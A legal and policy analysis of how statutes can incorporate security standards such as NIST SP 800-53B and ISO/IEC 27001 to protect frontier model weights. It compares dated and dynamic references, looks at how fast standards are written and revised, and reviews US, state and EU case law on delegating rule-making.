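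For model weights, Ohio's fixed year is more predictable than Nevada's deadline because the standards body cannot shorten it. It is also rather crude, because a year seems reasonable for rebuilding part of a data centre but much too long for fixing a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting.

### Four versions of one clause

A legislature that wanted to protect weights could begin with these words: "A frontier developer shall apply the high baseline of NIST SP 800-53B to every system that stores or runs unreleased model weights". It could then finish the sentence in any of the following ways, all invented:

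- Dated edition: "as the baseline exists on January 1, 2027."
- As amended: "as amended from time to time."
- Agency update: "as the baseline exists on January 1, 2027, or in a later edition that the Department adopts by rule, from a date that the Department sets."
- Equivalent: "as the baseline exists on January 1, 2027, or other measures that protect the weights at least as well."

Three of these endings give a calendar date, as the toy law does, because NIST can change a text without changing the edition's name. It did this with SP 800-53 in August 2025.

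The table shows what would happen to a developer under each ending if NIST made the high baseline stricter, weakened it or withdrew the document.

| What NIST does | Dated edition | As amended | Agency update | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Optional | Compulsory at once | Compulsory if and when the Department adopts it | Optional |
| Drops AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for atypical use | Still compulsory | Optional at once | Still compulsory, unless the Department adopts the change | Still compulsory, unless other measures protect as well |
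| Withdraws SP 800-53B | Old text still binds | Unclear | Old text binds until the Department replaces it | Old text, or something as good |

**A stricter edition.** The "as amended" ending gets exfiltration prevention into the law fastest, but it would put nearly every developer in violation on the first day. The regulator would have to ignore these violations at first, and developers would have to guess for how long. A grace period like Ohio's would solve this. With the dated and equivalent endings, developers may adopt the new control voluntarily, but those that do are probably the ones that least need a legal requirement.

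The agency update depends on the Department acting. If it is short of staff, the 2027 baseline could stay in force for a decade. The toy law addresses this by making adoption the default, so the new edition takes effect even if the agency does nothing.

**A weaker edition.** NIST could have good reasons to drop a control. It writes for a wide range of federal systems, and monitoring for atypical use might produce too many false alarms in an ordinary office. If the law adopts the standard "as amended," a developer could then switch off the monitoring that might catch a researcher copying model weights, even though no legislator had decided that this was safe.

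The toy law's default is a weakness here because a worse edition takes effect if the Commission doesn't object within 90 days. Most new editions also improve some things and weaken others. The toy law partly allows for this by referring to "the revision or a section of the revision", which suggests that the Commission can accept only the sections that improve the standard. A weight-security law could give its agency the same power more clearly.

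Renaming a document causes little trouble if the law cites it by number, as with NIST's renamed overlay project. Ohio's list identifies one framework only by its title, "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity". NIST dropped that title in 2024, when it published version 2.0 as the Cybersecurity Framework. The statute doesn't settle whether the reference covers the renamed version, but a court would very probably treat it as the current version of the same document.

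Withdrawal of a standard is harder to handle. Under the "as amended" ending, a developer could argue that its duty ended when the standard was withdrawn, and the regulator would reply that the last edition still applied. One more sentence in the law could settle this. Nevada's statute provides for a successor to the PCI council but not to the standard, while the toy law mentions "a successor standard". Under the dated ending, developers would have to keep following the old text even if NIST had withdrawn it for being harmful.

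An "or equivalent" clause lets a developer replace a harmful control immediately, but someone has to judge whether the replacement is as good. If the developer's own managers do, the clause adds little to the tailoring that SP 800-53B already allows, so an outside auditor or the Department would have to approve the substitute.

The agency update handles all three events best if the agency has staff who understand the subject. A legislature could strengthen it by also letting the agency approve equivalents. A state with no suitable agency might do better with a dated edition and equivalents approved by an independent auditor.

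### Standards that point to other standards

SP 800-53B lists its controls by number, and their full wording is in SP 800-53. If NIST rewrote a control in SP 800-53 but left the baselines in SP 800-53B unchanged, it would be unclear, even with the dated ending, whether developers had to follow the old wording or the new one.

Encryption shows how long such a chain can get:

1. The law names the high baseline in SP 800-53B.
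2. The baseline includes SC-13, on cryptographic protection, whose wording is in SP 800-53.
3. SC-13 has a blank for the type of cryptography. One of NIST's examples is cryptography validated under a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS), a type of standard written for federal agencies.
4. FIPS 140-3 sets out what a validated product must do, and relies on further NIST documents for the list of approved algorithms.
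5. Each algorithm has a standard of its own, such as FIPS 197 for AES, a common method of encrypting stored files.

NIST can revise each of these documents separately. A legislator could read all of SP 800-53B before voting without seeing any algorithms. If the documents further down the chain are cited without dates, the law's requirements can change even though its reference looks static.

Federal practice does not solve the problem. In its final rule on incorporation by reference, the Office of the Federal Register (2014) explained that it approves only the document a regulation names and has no mechanism for approving the standards cited in that document. It leaves agencies to decide whether companies must follow those standards too. The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies explain the legal effect of these secondary documents, which is also good advice for legislatures.

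NIST says its planned AI overlays will draw on SP 800-53 and three other publications, including AI 800-1, which the project page still listed as a draft in October 2026. A law that named a finished overlay could therefore lead a developer to an unfinished document.

Nevada's definition of encryption handles this better than most. A business must use a technology that "an established standards setting body" has adopted, and the definition gives FIPS as an example. The technology must also make the data indecipherable to anyone without the key. If someone breaks an algorithm, it may therefore stop counting as encryption in Nevada even while it remains in the standard. The state's technology office can also approve other methods by regulation after a well-founded petition. But a business may not know when its algorithm has stopped qualifying.

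### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on this kind of failure. Researchers at each company had independently discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography that secures the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

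The statement names no algorithms and the companies are withholding their methods, so it is unclear which standards and which protections for model weights are affected. Developers use cryptography to encrypt stored weights, protect transfers between data centres and check who is logging in, and the findings might matter for all of these uses or none.

The companies identified NIST's post-quantum standards as a safe alternative. These standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems to the standards several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

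If a legislature had passed a weight-security law in early 2024 that required developers to use algorithms from a list as it then stood, the list would not include NIST's first post-quantum standards, which NIST published that August. A developer that replaced an old algorithm with a new one in 2027 would make its weights safer but break the law. It could use both together, so that a thief would have to break both, but this would take extra engineering. The law would also let a less careful developer keep relying on the old algorithm alone.

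A dynamic reference would have let developers use the new standards from August 2024, but it would not have forced them to stop using a weak algorithm until NIST removed it from the list. In this case, the developers knew about the weaknesses before the public did.

The "or equivalent" wording would let a developer switch immediately. Normally the developer would have to show that the new method was at least as good, which is difficult when the evidence is secret. In this case, it could cite the government's public call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Equivalence could be harder to show next time, because a weakness could appear in an algorithm that has no tested replacement.

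An agency with the power to update the law could order a change without publishing the details of the weakness. This would be useful, but developers would have to obey the order without being able to check the reasons for it. It would also work only if the agency knew about the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, and the statement does not mention any state regulator.

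A legislature can avoid most of these problems by leaving algorithms out of the statute. An invented clause could read:

- "A frontier developer shall encrypt stored model weights with a method that NIST currently approves. If the Department gives notice that a method is unsafe, the developer shall stop using it by the date in the notice."

The Department would need to choose the date carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI have large security teams and knew about the weaknesses early, yet they gave themselves almost seven months from the announcement to finish moving their systems. A fixed 90-day limit might be impossible to meet, and a developer that rushed could introduce new weaknesses.

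### Fair notice and outdated rules

The best argument for a dated edition is fair notice. A company should be able to find out what the law requires before the state punishes it, and with a dated edition, developers, auditors and courts all work from the same requirements. This matters when a single violation can carry a penalty of $1 million.

The argument is weaker for frontier developers than for the businesses that Nevada regulates. A restaurant owner has little time to follow the PCI council's publications, while a company that trains frontier models can pay someone to read every NIST release. The developer mainly needs time to make the changes, and a dynamic reference with a reasonable grace period gives it both notice and time.

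The main argument against fixed editions is that legislatures and agencies forget to update them. One commenter told the Office of the Federal Register that two-thirds of the standards incorporated into federal regulations dated from 1995 or earlier, a figure the office did not confirm. An old standard for steel bolts may still be good, but an equally old standard for computer security would be nearly useless against a modern attacker.

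One remedy is regular review. From 1979 to 1982, the office approved incorporated documents for only a year at a time, but it stopped because this was neither practical nor efficient. The FRONTIER Act's annual review would be more manageable, since one official would review one set of rules, but the official could still keep an old edition after each review.

Automatic updates avoid this neglect, but they can change the law without the public noticing. Developers would probably notice because they have to comply, but legislators, reporters and employees might not, especially if the change were in a document that the law reaches only through several other documents. An agency could reduce this problem with little effort by publishing a short notice of what each new edition changed.

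Some requirements also go out of date more slowly than others. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights will probably make sense for as long as people have access to them, so a legislature can safely write it into the statute. Algorithms and monitoring methods change much faster, so an agency should be able to update the requirements for them. The agency should also be able to keep the current edition of a standard in force when a new one comes out too soon, as the Defense Department did for its contractors in 2024.

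Developers face the same choice when they write their own frameworks under California's SB 53. A company that promises to follow "the current version" of SP 800-53 could breach its own framework the day after NIST revises the catalogue. If it promises to follow the August 2025 version, it avoids that risk, but the promise gradually goes out of date. It could instead borrow Ohio's grace period and write, "We adopt each new edition within one year of its publication."

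## How quickly standards are written and revised

A law that automatically adopts each new edition of a standard still depends on the standards body to write one. NIST's last two major revisions of SP 800-53 came more than seven years apart, and the last two editions of ISO/IEC 27001 came nine years apart. During those gaps, a dynamic reference to either standard would have kept pointing to much the same text.

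### How NIST revises its catalogue

NIST's staff write a draft, often with experts from other agencies, and put it online for public comment, usually for one or two months. They then revise it in response to the comments and publish either another draft or the final version. Commenters have no vote, so NIST can finish a document that some of them still oppose.

A major revision takes years even without a vote. The first public draft of Revision 5 came out in August 2017, the last one in March 2020 and the final catalogue in September 2020. Small changes can go much faster:

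- In October 2023, NIST gave the public two weeks to comment on new controls for the systems that check users' identities. It published them on 7 November as Release 5.1.1.
- On 6 June 2025, an executive order told NIST to add guidance on deploying software patches safely. NIST again took comments for two weeks, and it published Release 5.2.0 on 27 August, 82 days after the order.

| Document | Edition | Published | Time since the previous edition |
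|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | First | February 2005 | – |
| | Revision 1 | December 2006 | 1 year 10 months |
| | Revision 2 | December 2007 | 1 year |
| | Revision 3 | August 2009 | 1 year 8 months |
| | Revision 4 | April 2013 | 3 years 8 months |
| | Revision 5 | September 2020 | 7 years 5 months |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | First | October 2005 | – |
| | Second | October 2013 | 8 years |
| | Third | October 2022 | 9 years |

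NIST updates its controls faster than the table suggests. It added the first new control to Revision 5 a little over three years after publication, and added others less than two years after that. But each of these releases changed only a few controls, and NIST let organisations put off the 2023 changes until the next major revision, so a quick release does not guarantee that organisations will change their security quickly.

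Companies certified under the previous edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so until then a company could hold a valid certificate under a text that was twelve years old. ISO and IEC have amended the standard since 2022, but the amendment only requires companies to consider whether climate change is relevant to their security management.

### How ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC reach agreement

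Experts nominated by national standards organisations write ISO and IEC standards, and the national organisations vote on them. The usual stages are:

1. Proposal: the committee's members vote on whether to start the project, typically over 12 weeks.
2. Working draft: a group of experts writes the text. This has no fixed length and often takes a year or more.
3. Committee draft: national members send comments, typically over eight weeks, and the experts answer them. Some projects skip this stage, and others go through it more than once.
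4. Enquiry: every national member can comment and vote on a nearly finished text over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. Final vote: members vote yes or no over eight weeks.

ISO's voting and comment periods add up to 40 weeks, but a typical project takes about three years, so most of the time is spent writing the text and settling disagreements about it. A committee has to try to resolve any sustained objection from an important group of stakeholders, although ISO does not require unanimity. A company that would lose money under a strict requirement has an incentive to keep objecting, and the experts who have to respond are mostly volunteers with other jobs.

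The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology (CENELEC) follow much the same process, with votes weighted by country. Harmonised standards have an extra final stage, in which the Commission assesses the text before citing the standard in the Official Journal. European standards take six years on average, according to Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

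### The late standards for the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it. The Commission lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All of them concern high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Following these standards shows that such a product is safe to sell, but not that the weights of a frontier model are protected.

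The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed both the first deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

In 2024 the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's scientists, attributed the delay to difficulty agreeing on what each standard should cover. The committee also could not simply adopt international standards, because those tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the AI Act protects the people affected by AI.

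The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the Commission was mainly blaming delays on a shortage of technical expertise. The joint committee, JTC 21, had about 200 experts from some 25 countries, with more than 1,000 others involved at national level, according to its chair, Hallensleben (2025), in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*. But far fewer people can write a requirement that an auditor could test than can object to one. The draft on risk management alone had drawn more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

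In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes:

- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for final comments.
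- If a draft passed its enquiry, it could skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

The drafting group addressed the larger cause of delay, because a few people can agree on wording faster than 200 can. Skipping the final vote saves about two months, plus the time it takes to answer the comments. But CEN and CENELEC might then publish a standard with faults that commenters had already pointed out. That may be tolerable in a standard on record-keeping, but in a security standard, a thief could learn of a fault from the same comments, or find it independently, before the next version came out.

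EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to be cited in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. That was three years and five months after the original request. One week later, the European Parliament's timeline still listed it as the only requested standard to have been cited.

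The cybersecurity standard, EN 18282, is further behind. Work began in October 2024. When the Commission reviewed a working draft in 2025, it found that the text would not qualify as a harmonised standard, and the drafters had to rewrite much of it. Germany's national standards body published the new draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July (DIN, 2026). EN 18286 took almost nine months to reach the Official Journal after its enquiry closed. At the same pace, EN 18282 would get there in April 2027, so it will probably miss its end-of-2026 target.

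Even then, the standard would do little to protect model weights from theft. DIN's project description, *Artificial intelligence*, limits it to security problems specific to AI and excludes "conventional cybersecurity". Stolen passwords, bribed staff and unpatched servers would mostly be left to other standards.

The delay also changed the law. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment gives late standards as one of the reasons. It sets fixed dates, whereas the Commission had originally proposed tying the start of these rules to the availability of standards and other support. That would have given the committee considerable power over when the rules began to apply.

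Some European standards are written faster. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for connected products such as routers and smart locks. The Commission requested standards for it in February 2025, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 21 months, compared with 38 for EN 18286. Product security is an older field with more existing text to borrow, which probably explains part of the difference.

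### Frontier models still have no requested standard

The European Commission has not yet requested a harmonised standard for the Article 55 duty to protect general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is the duty that matters most for model weights. The 2023 standardisation request left these models out, and so did its 2025 replacement. Hallensleben expected a separate request in the second half of 2025, but according to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had still not issued one as of October 2026.

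If the Commission made the request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the EU would have its standard in June 2030. A committee could finish sooner by starting from the code of practice or the RAND levels, but it could also take longer because experts agree less about how to stop foreign intelligence services than about how to run a quality management system.

The code of practice took about ten months to write, from September 2024 to July 2025. Hallensleben's comparison of the two processes suggests why it was quicker to write than a harmonised standard. The national standards organisations of about 25 countries decide on a harmonised standard. The Commission's AI Office decided on the code, and hired outsiders to run the discussions. Hundreds of participants could comment on the code, but none could block it. However, the code brings no presumption of conformity.

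### The UK's faster route

The British government used a shorter process for its rules on AI security. It consulted on a draft from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and published the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. The government then took the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026.

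ETSI produced a specification 11 months after the consultation began and a standard after 20 months. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) says the government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is "usually fast". The government also brought a finished text, so ETSI's members did not have to start by arguing about what the standard should cover.

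The content was also easy to agree on, with at least 83% of respondents supporting each principle in the draft. But the code's specific provision on weights is a single sentence, under which developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where training data or weights could be confidential. "Proportionate" leaves as much open as "adequate" does in the AI Act. Other provisions help somewhat, such as one requiring separate development environments with limited access, but developers could meet them with defences of very different strength.

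When asked whether the draft had enough detail, 45% of respondents said yes and 32% said no. The government did not want to be prescriptive, so it kept the code general and commissioned an implementation guide. A legislature that named the ETSI standard would get a recent document written for AI, but one with little guidance on how to stop someone copying a weight file. The UK's record is therefore evidence that a standards body can publish general principles quickly, but weaker evidence that it can quickly agree on demanding controls.

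### What changed between April and December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether a model can take them over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had hardened this network and not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

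The test was easier than a real theft in some ways. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A frontier developer has staff who respond to alarms, and its network may be better designed. The result does not show that these models could steal a developer's weights.

The institute also ran the models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. This makes the result less worrying for a local business, but it should still concern developers protecting their model weights just as much, because someone who has stolen one capable model can remove its safeguards and use it to attack another developer.

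RAND's scale assumes that an amateur spends up to $1,000 on an operation. If an amateur with a capable model can do on that budget what used to take a professional team, RAND's attacker grades still make sense, but its 2024 estimates of what each grade can do are out of date. A checklist that was enough for SL2 might then no longer stop the attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

All of this happened in about eight months, which is less time than EN 18286 took to get from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal.

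### Which parts of a standard go out of date

Revision histories show that many basic controls have lasted well over a decade, which suggests that standards can still be useful against fast-improving attackers even if they are revised slowly.

Least privilege, the rule that accounts should have only the access a job requires, was in the first edition of SP 800-53 in 2005. Dual authorisation has been there since 2009. Both would still hinder a thief, including an AI agent with a stolen password. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, published nine years after the previous one, merged and reworded many controls, but only 11 of its 93 were new.

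Two of those 11, however, were preventing data leakage and monitoring systems for unusual behaviour, which are among the most relevant to the theft of weights. Good security teams had been doing both for years. The age of a standard is a poor guide to its quality, because a law that relied on the 2013 edition would have had mostly sound controls but lacked some where it most needed them.

Specific requirements can become outdated before a standard is revised. Revision 4 of SP 800-53 required organisations to set a maximum lifetime for passwords. In June 2017, NIST advised in separate guidance on digital identity against making people change passwords on a schedule, because they tend to choose weaker ones. SP 800-53 kept the requirement until September 2020, so for three years an organisation bound to Revision 4 had to follow a rule that NIST no longer thought wise, although it could have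 reduced the harm by setting a very long lifetime.

Deadlines for installing software updates are a more pressing example. SP 800-53 requires organisations to install security updates within a period that they choose, and FedRAMP set that period at 30 days for cloud services. If an AI model can study an update, work out which flaw it fixes and attack unpatched machines the same day, 30 days is far too long. The deadline would need to be shorter, but the rest of the control would still be sensible.

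Some numerical limits go out of date more slowly. A limit on outgoing data could plausibly last for years with only an occasional review, because a more skilled attacker cannot send more data through the same cable.

| Part of a standard | Example | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Two people approve any copying of weights | Very little |
| Physical limit | Copying the weights takes at least 60 days | Better compression or attackers who hide for longer |
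| Deadline | Install security updates within 30 days | Faster attacks on known flaws |
| List of threats | What an amateur with $1,000 can do | Each new generation of models |

### Ways to keep up

A standards body can publish an interim specification while it works on the full standard, as ETSI did in April 2025. The EU's version is "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. As enacted in 2024, Article 41 of the AI Act allows this only after the Commission has requested a standard. The Commission therefore cannot use common specifications to fill in the details of Article 55 until it makes the request that Hallensleben expected in 2025. Making that request would take little effort and would let the Commission write the specifications itself if the committee were late again.

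In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider reforms, which Parliament and the Council have yet to consider. According to The Brussels Times, the reforms would set clearer deadlines, allow interim texts to support conformity and accept specifications from other organisations when the need is urgent. The Commission expects them to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. That would be a real improvement for batteries or building materials, but it is still very slow for AI. If a standard took four years and was finished in December 2026, work on it would have begun within days or weeks of ChatGPT's release.

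Interim texts also carry a risk for developers, who may have to redo work if the final standard differs. Rebuilding part of a data centre costs much more than changing a monitoring rule, so interim specifications suit software and procedures better than buildings and hardware.

**Frequent minor releases.** NIST revised its catalogue in 82 days in 2025, which is the best evidence that a large catalogue can change quickly. It helped that the change was narrow, that an executive order set a deadline and that NIST did not need anyone's vote. The two-week comment period was short enough that a small company or a university researcher could easily have missed it. Two weeks seems acceptable for a new deadline or a few added controls, but it is too short to find out whether a requirement works when the change could cost developers hundreds of millions of dollars.

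NIST also needs enough staff to write minor releases. A law that relied on them for frontier developers would depend on an agency that has not yet issued the first version of its AI overlays.

**Review dates.** ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but a review can end with a decision to keep the text, so a scheduled review does not guarantee a revision. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, went eight and then nine years between editions. A five-year review cycle is also much too long for anything in the lower rows of the table.

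A legislature could link reviews to events as well as dates. An invented clause might read:

- "The Department shall review the deadlines for installing updates and responding to alerts every six months, and within 30 days after a government testing body reports that an AI model has compromised, without human help, a network of a kind that no model had compromised before."

Under this clause, the April and December results would each have led to a review. The Department might reasonably have changed nothing in April, when the network was small and weakly defended, and shortened the deadlines in December. The clause would work only while testers kept building harder networks. The two OpenAI models have now beaten the institute's hardest network in every completed run, so the institute needs a harder one before it can detect the next jump in capability.

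## Letting outside bodies write binding rules

If a law automatically follows each new edition of a standard, the people who revise the standard also revise the law. Critics say this gives away power that belongs to the legislature. Their argument has three premises:

1. Only the legislature may make law.
2. When a law adopts a standard's future editions, whoever writes the next edition changes the law.
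3. Nobody elected those writers, and some of them may work for the companies that the law regulates.

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and state constitutions have similar rules. Courts have rarely applied these rules strictly, because no legislature could settle every detail of aircraft maintenance or tax forms. Courts let legislatures leave details to agencies, and most disputes are about how much an agency may decide.

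If a law automatically adopts each new edition of a standard, the body that writes the standard can change the law. The legislature can repeal the reference, but that takes a majority vote, while a new edition takes effect without one. Whether the standards body is accountable depends on which body it is. NIST's staff answer to the Commerce secretary, who answers to an elected president, while ISO and IEC answer to their member organisations.

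The objection is therefore much stronger against some references than others:

- **A fixed private text**, such as the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. Legislators can read it before they vote, and courts generally treat it as if the legislature had written it. Companies may have helped to draft it, but lobbyists also draft bills.
- **Future texts by a public agency**, such as SP 800-53B "as amended". The legislature gives up control over the content, but to officials with public duties.
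- **Future texts by a private body**, such as ISO/IEC 27001 "as amended", or the payment card standard in Nevada's law. All three premises can apply here.

### What the US Supreme Court allows

The leading case against private rule-making is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal set maximum working hours for the whole industry by agreement with representatives of more than half the miners. Similar agreements set minimum wages in each district. According to the case summary on Justia, a mine owner who refused to take part faced a prohibitive tax and could not sell coal to the federal government or its contractors.

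The Supreme Court held that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from losing their liberty or property without due process of law. It objected to the rule-makers' interests as well as their private status. A post on the law blog Balkinization, *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017), quotes the Court contrasting them with an official body, which is "presumptively disinterested".

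A clause requiring every frontier developer to follow security rules agreed by the largest few would closely resemble the arrangement in *Carter Coal*. The largest developers could choose controls that they already had and that a smaller rival could not afford. A reference to future editions of ISO/IEC 27001 is less similar, because national standards organisations vote on the standard and it serves companies of every kind. Defenders of the reference could add that ISO and IEC don't write the standard to make American law. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a similar argument in *State v. Wakeen* (1953), about a statute that used a privately written reference book to define drugs. The argument would weaken if developers sent more people to the committee because the standard had become law.

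The 2015 Amtrak case concerned a body that was harder to classify. In 2008, Congress gave Amtrak, the passenger railway, and the Federal Railroad Administration joint power to set performance standards, covering delays caused by the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses. According to Justia's *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015), an appeals court had found that Amtrak was a private corporation and so could not hold regulatory power. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and treated Amtrak as part of the government for this purpose, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads*. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules Amtrak is government entity, punts on regulatory power* (2015) reports that the Court sent back the question of whether the joint power was constitutional without deciding it.

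The appeals court struck the arrangement down again in 2016 because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the rules it was helping to write. In 2018 it accepted the arrangement after removing an arbitrator who could have overruled the Railroad Administration. The Railroad Administration, a neutral agency, could then refuse anything Amtrak proposed. These rulings favor a clause that names NIST, which is plainly part of the government and doesn't sell AI models. They would be a problem for a government-owned company that trained frontier models and wrote security rules for its competitors.

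*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is the most useful of the three cases for drafters. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies a fee to subsidise service for groups such as poor and rural customers. A private non-profit company estimates the costs, and the FCC sets the fee. The challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had passed too much of it on to the private company. The Supreme Court (2025) rejected both arguments by six votes to three.

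Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a general policy with limits on the agency's authority. The law in this case described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the FCC would update. The Court did not object, and observed that a law defining the service as a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The same reasoning supports a law that lets an agency update security requirements. But Congress should state the purpose and the limits, for example by requiring that the controls protect unreleased model weights from theft. If Congress wrote only "SP 800-53B as amended", a court would have to look for the principle in NIST's duty to protect federal systems.

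On the private company's role, the Court relied on *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), which upheld the law Congress passed to replace the one struck down in *Carter Coal*. Under the new law, boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. A private body may therefore recommend rules as long as the agency makes the decision. This holds even if the agency nearly always agrees, because the recommendations cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

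An Under Secretary of Commerce could therefore adopt every edition of ISO/IEC 27001 without changing a word. The law is less clear if the agency says nothing. The FCC's rules treat the fee it publishes as "deemed approved" after 14 days, and the challengers argued that this let the private company's figures become law by default. The Court answered that by then the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the fee itself. The toy safety law described earlier has no such step, since ASTM's revision takes effect unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects. A drafter who copied that law to protect model weights could remove most of the doubt by requiring an official to sign each new edition.

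The Court also rejected the idea that two lawful delegations can add up to an unlawful one. That ruling would help a law under which Congress instructs an agency and the agency relies on a private standards body.

Courts seldom strike down laws for delegating power to agencies. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. In the 2025 case, Justice Jackson questioned whether a separate doctrine against private delegation is viable. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues would enforce the limits on delegation more strictly. But Gorsuch and Justice Kavanaugh thought that delegations in foreign affairs raise fewer problems, because the president has powers of his own there, and Kavanaugh said the same of national security. A law against theft by foreign intelligence services might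 benefit from this reasoning if it relied on NIST, but probably not if it relied on ISO.

### State courts and a federal document

State constitutions determine how far a state legislature may delegate its power, so a state law could be struck down where a similar federal law would be upheld. The due process objection also applies to states. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let the owners of two-thirds of the property on a street decide how far back every house had to stand.

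A state that commits to following future editions of NIST's standards is delegating to the federal government. California has no role in managing NIST, so Californians have no state officials there to vote out. If a California law had required developers to follow NIST's SP 800-53 "as amended", the president's June 2025 order to NIST about software patches would have changed that law without any state official's consent.

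California Supreme Court cases point both ways on whether a law can adopt an outside body's future rules. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the court repeated an earlier statement that courts generally consider it unconstitutional to adopt another jurisdiction's future rules. It then interpreted a state law that relied on a US treaty with Japan to mean the treaty's terms at the time of enactment. The case also set a presumption that a reference to a specific text excludes later changes to that text unless the legislature intended otherwise. A California law that named SP 800-53B without a date would therefore probably mean the edition in force when the law passed.

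The court was more permissive in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). It upheld a proposed ordinance in the city of Alhambra that tied firefighters' minimum pay to the average in the city and county of Los Angeles, even though Alhambra had no say over wages there. The ordinance made the basic policy choice, and Los Angeles was unlikely to overpay its own firefighters. Similarly, federal agencies have to follow SP 800-53 themselves, so NIST has a reason to avoid needlessly expensive requirements. This incentive protects developers against an excessive standard, but it does much less to protect the public against one that is too weak to secure model weights.

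In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), New York's highest court struck down a state law that had made federal industry codes enforceable as state law. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), it held that the legislature could not let the Jockey Club, a private body, license people in horse racing. New York later amended its constitution so that its income tax law could follow future changes in federal tax law. Illinois's constitution has a similar provision. These provisions suggest that their drafters thought the legality of such automatic updates was doubtful enough to settle explicitly, though they don't prove that other automatic updates are unlawful.

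When a law delegates power to an official, the Illinois supreme court looks at how clearly the legislature has defined the task. Under *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the law should identify whom it regulates, the harm it aims to prevent and the means the official may use. Two years later, in *Thygesen v. Callahan*, the court struck down a law that let an official cap fees for cashing cheques, because the legislature had not adequately identified the harm. A law on securing model weights could meet this test fairly easily by naming large frontier developers, theft of weights and a list of security controls. But both cases concerned state officials, and a court might require more of a law that relied on federal officials.

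None of these decisions settles how a court would treat a NIST reference in a frontier AI law. A safe harbour like Ohio's should be easier to defend, because nobody has to follow the new edition. For a binding duty, citing a specific edition and letting a state agency update the citation avoids most of the uncertainty in all three states.

### Meroni and James Elliott

The EU's rule on delegation comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies operate a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges and won. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under its supervision, and not wide discretion to make policy. The private bodies also had to follow the rules that would have bound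 the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions.

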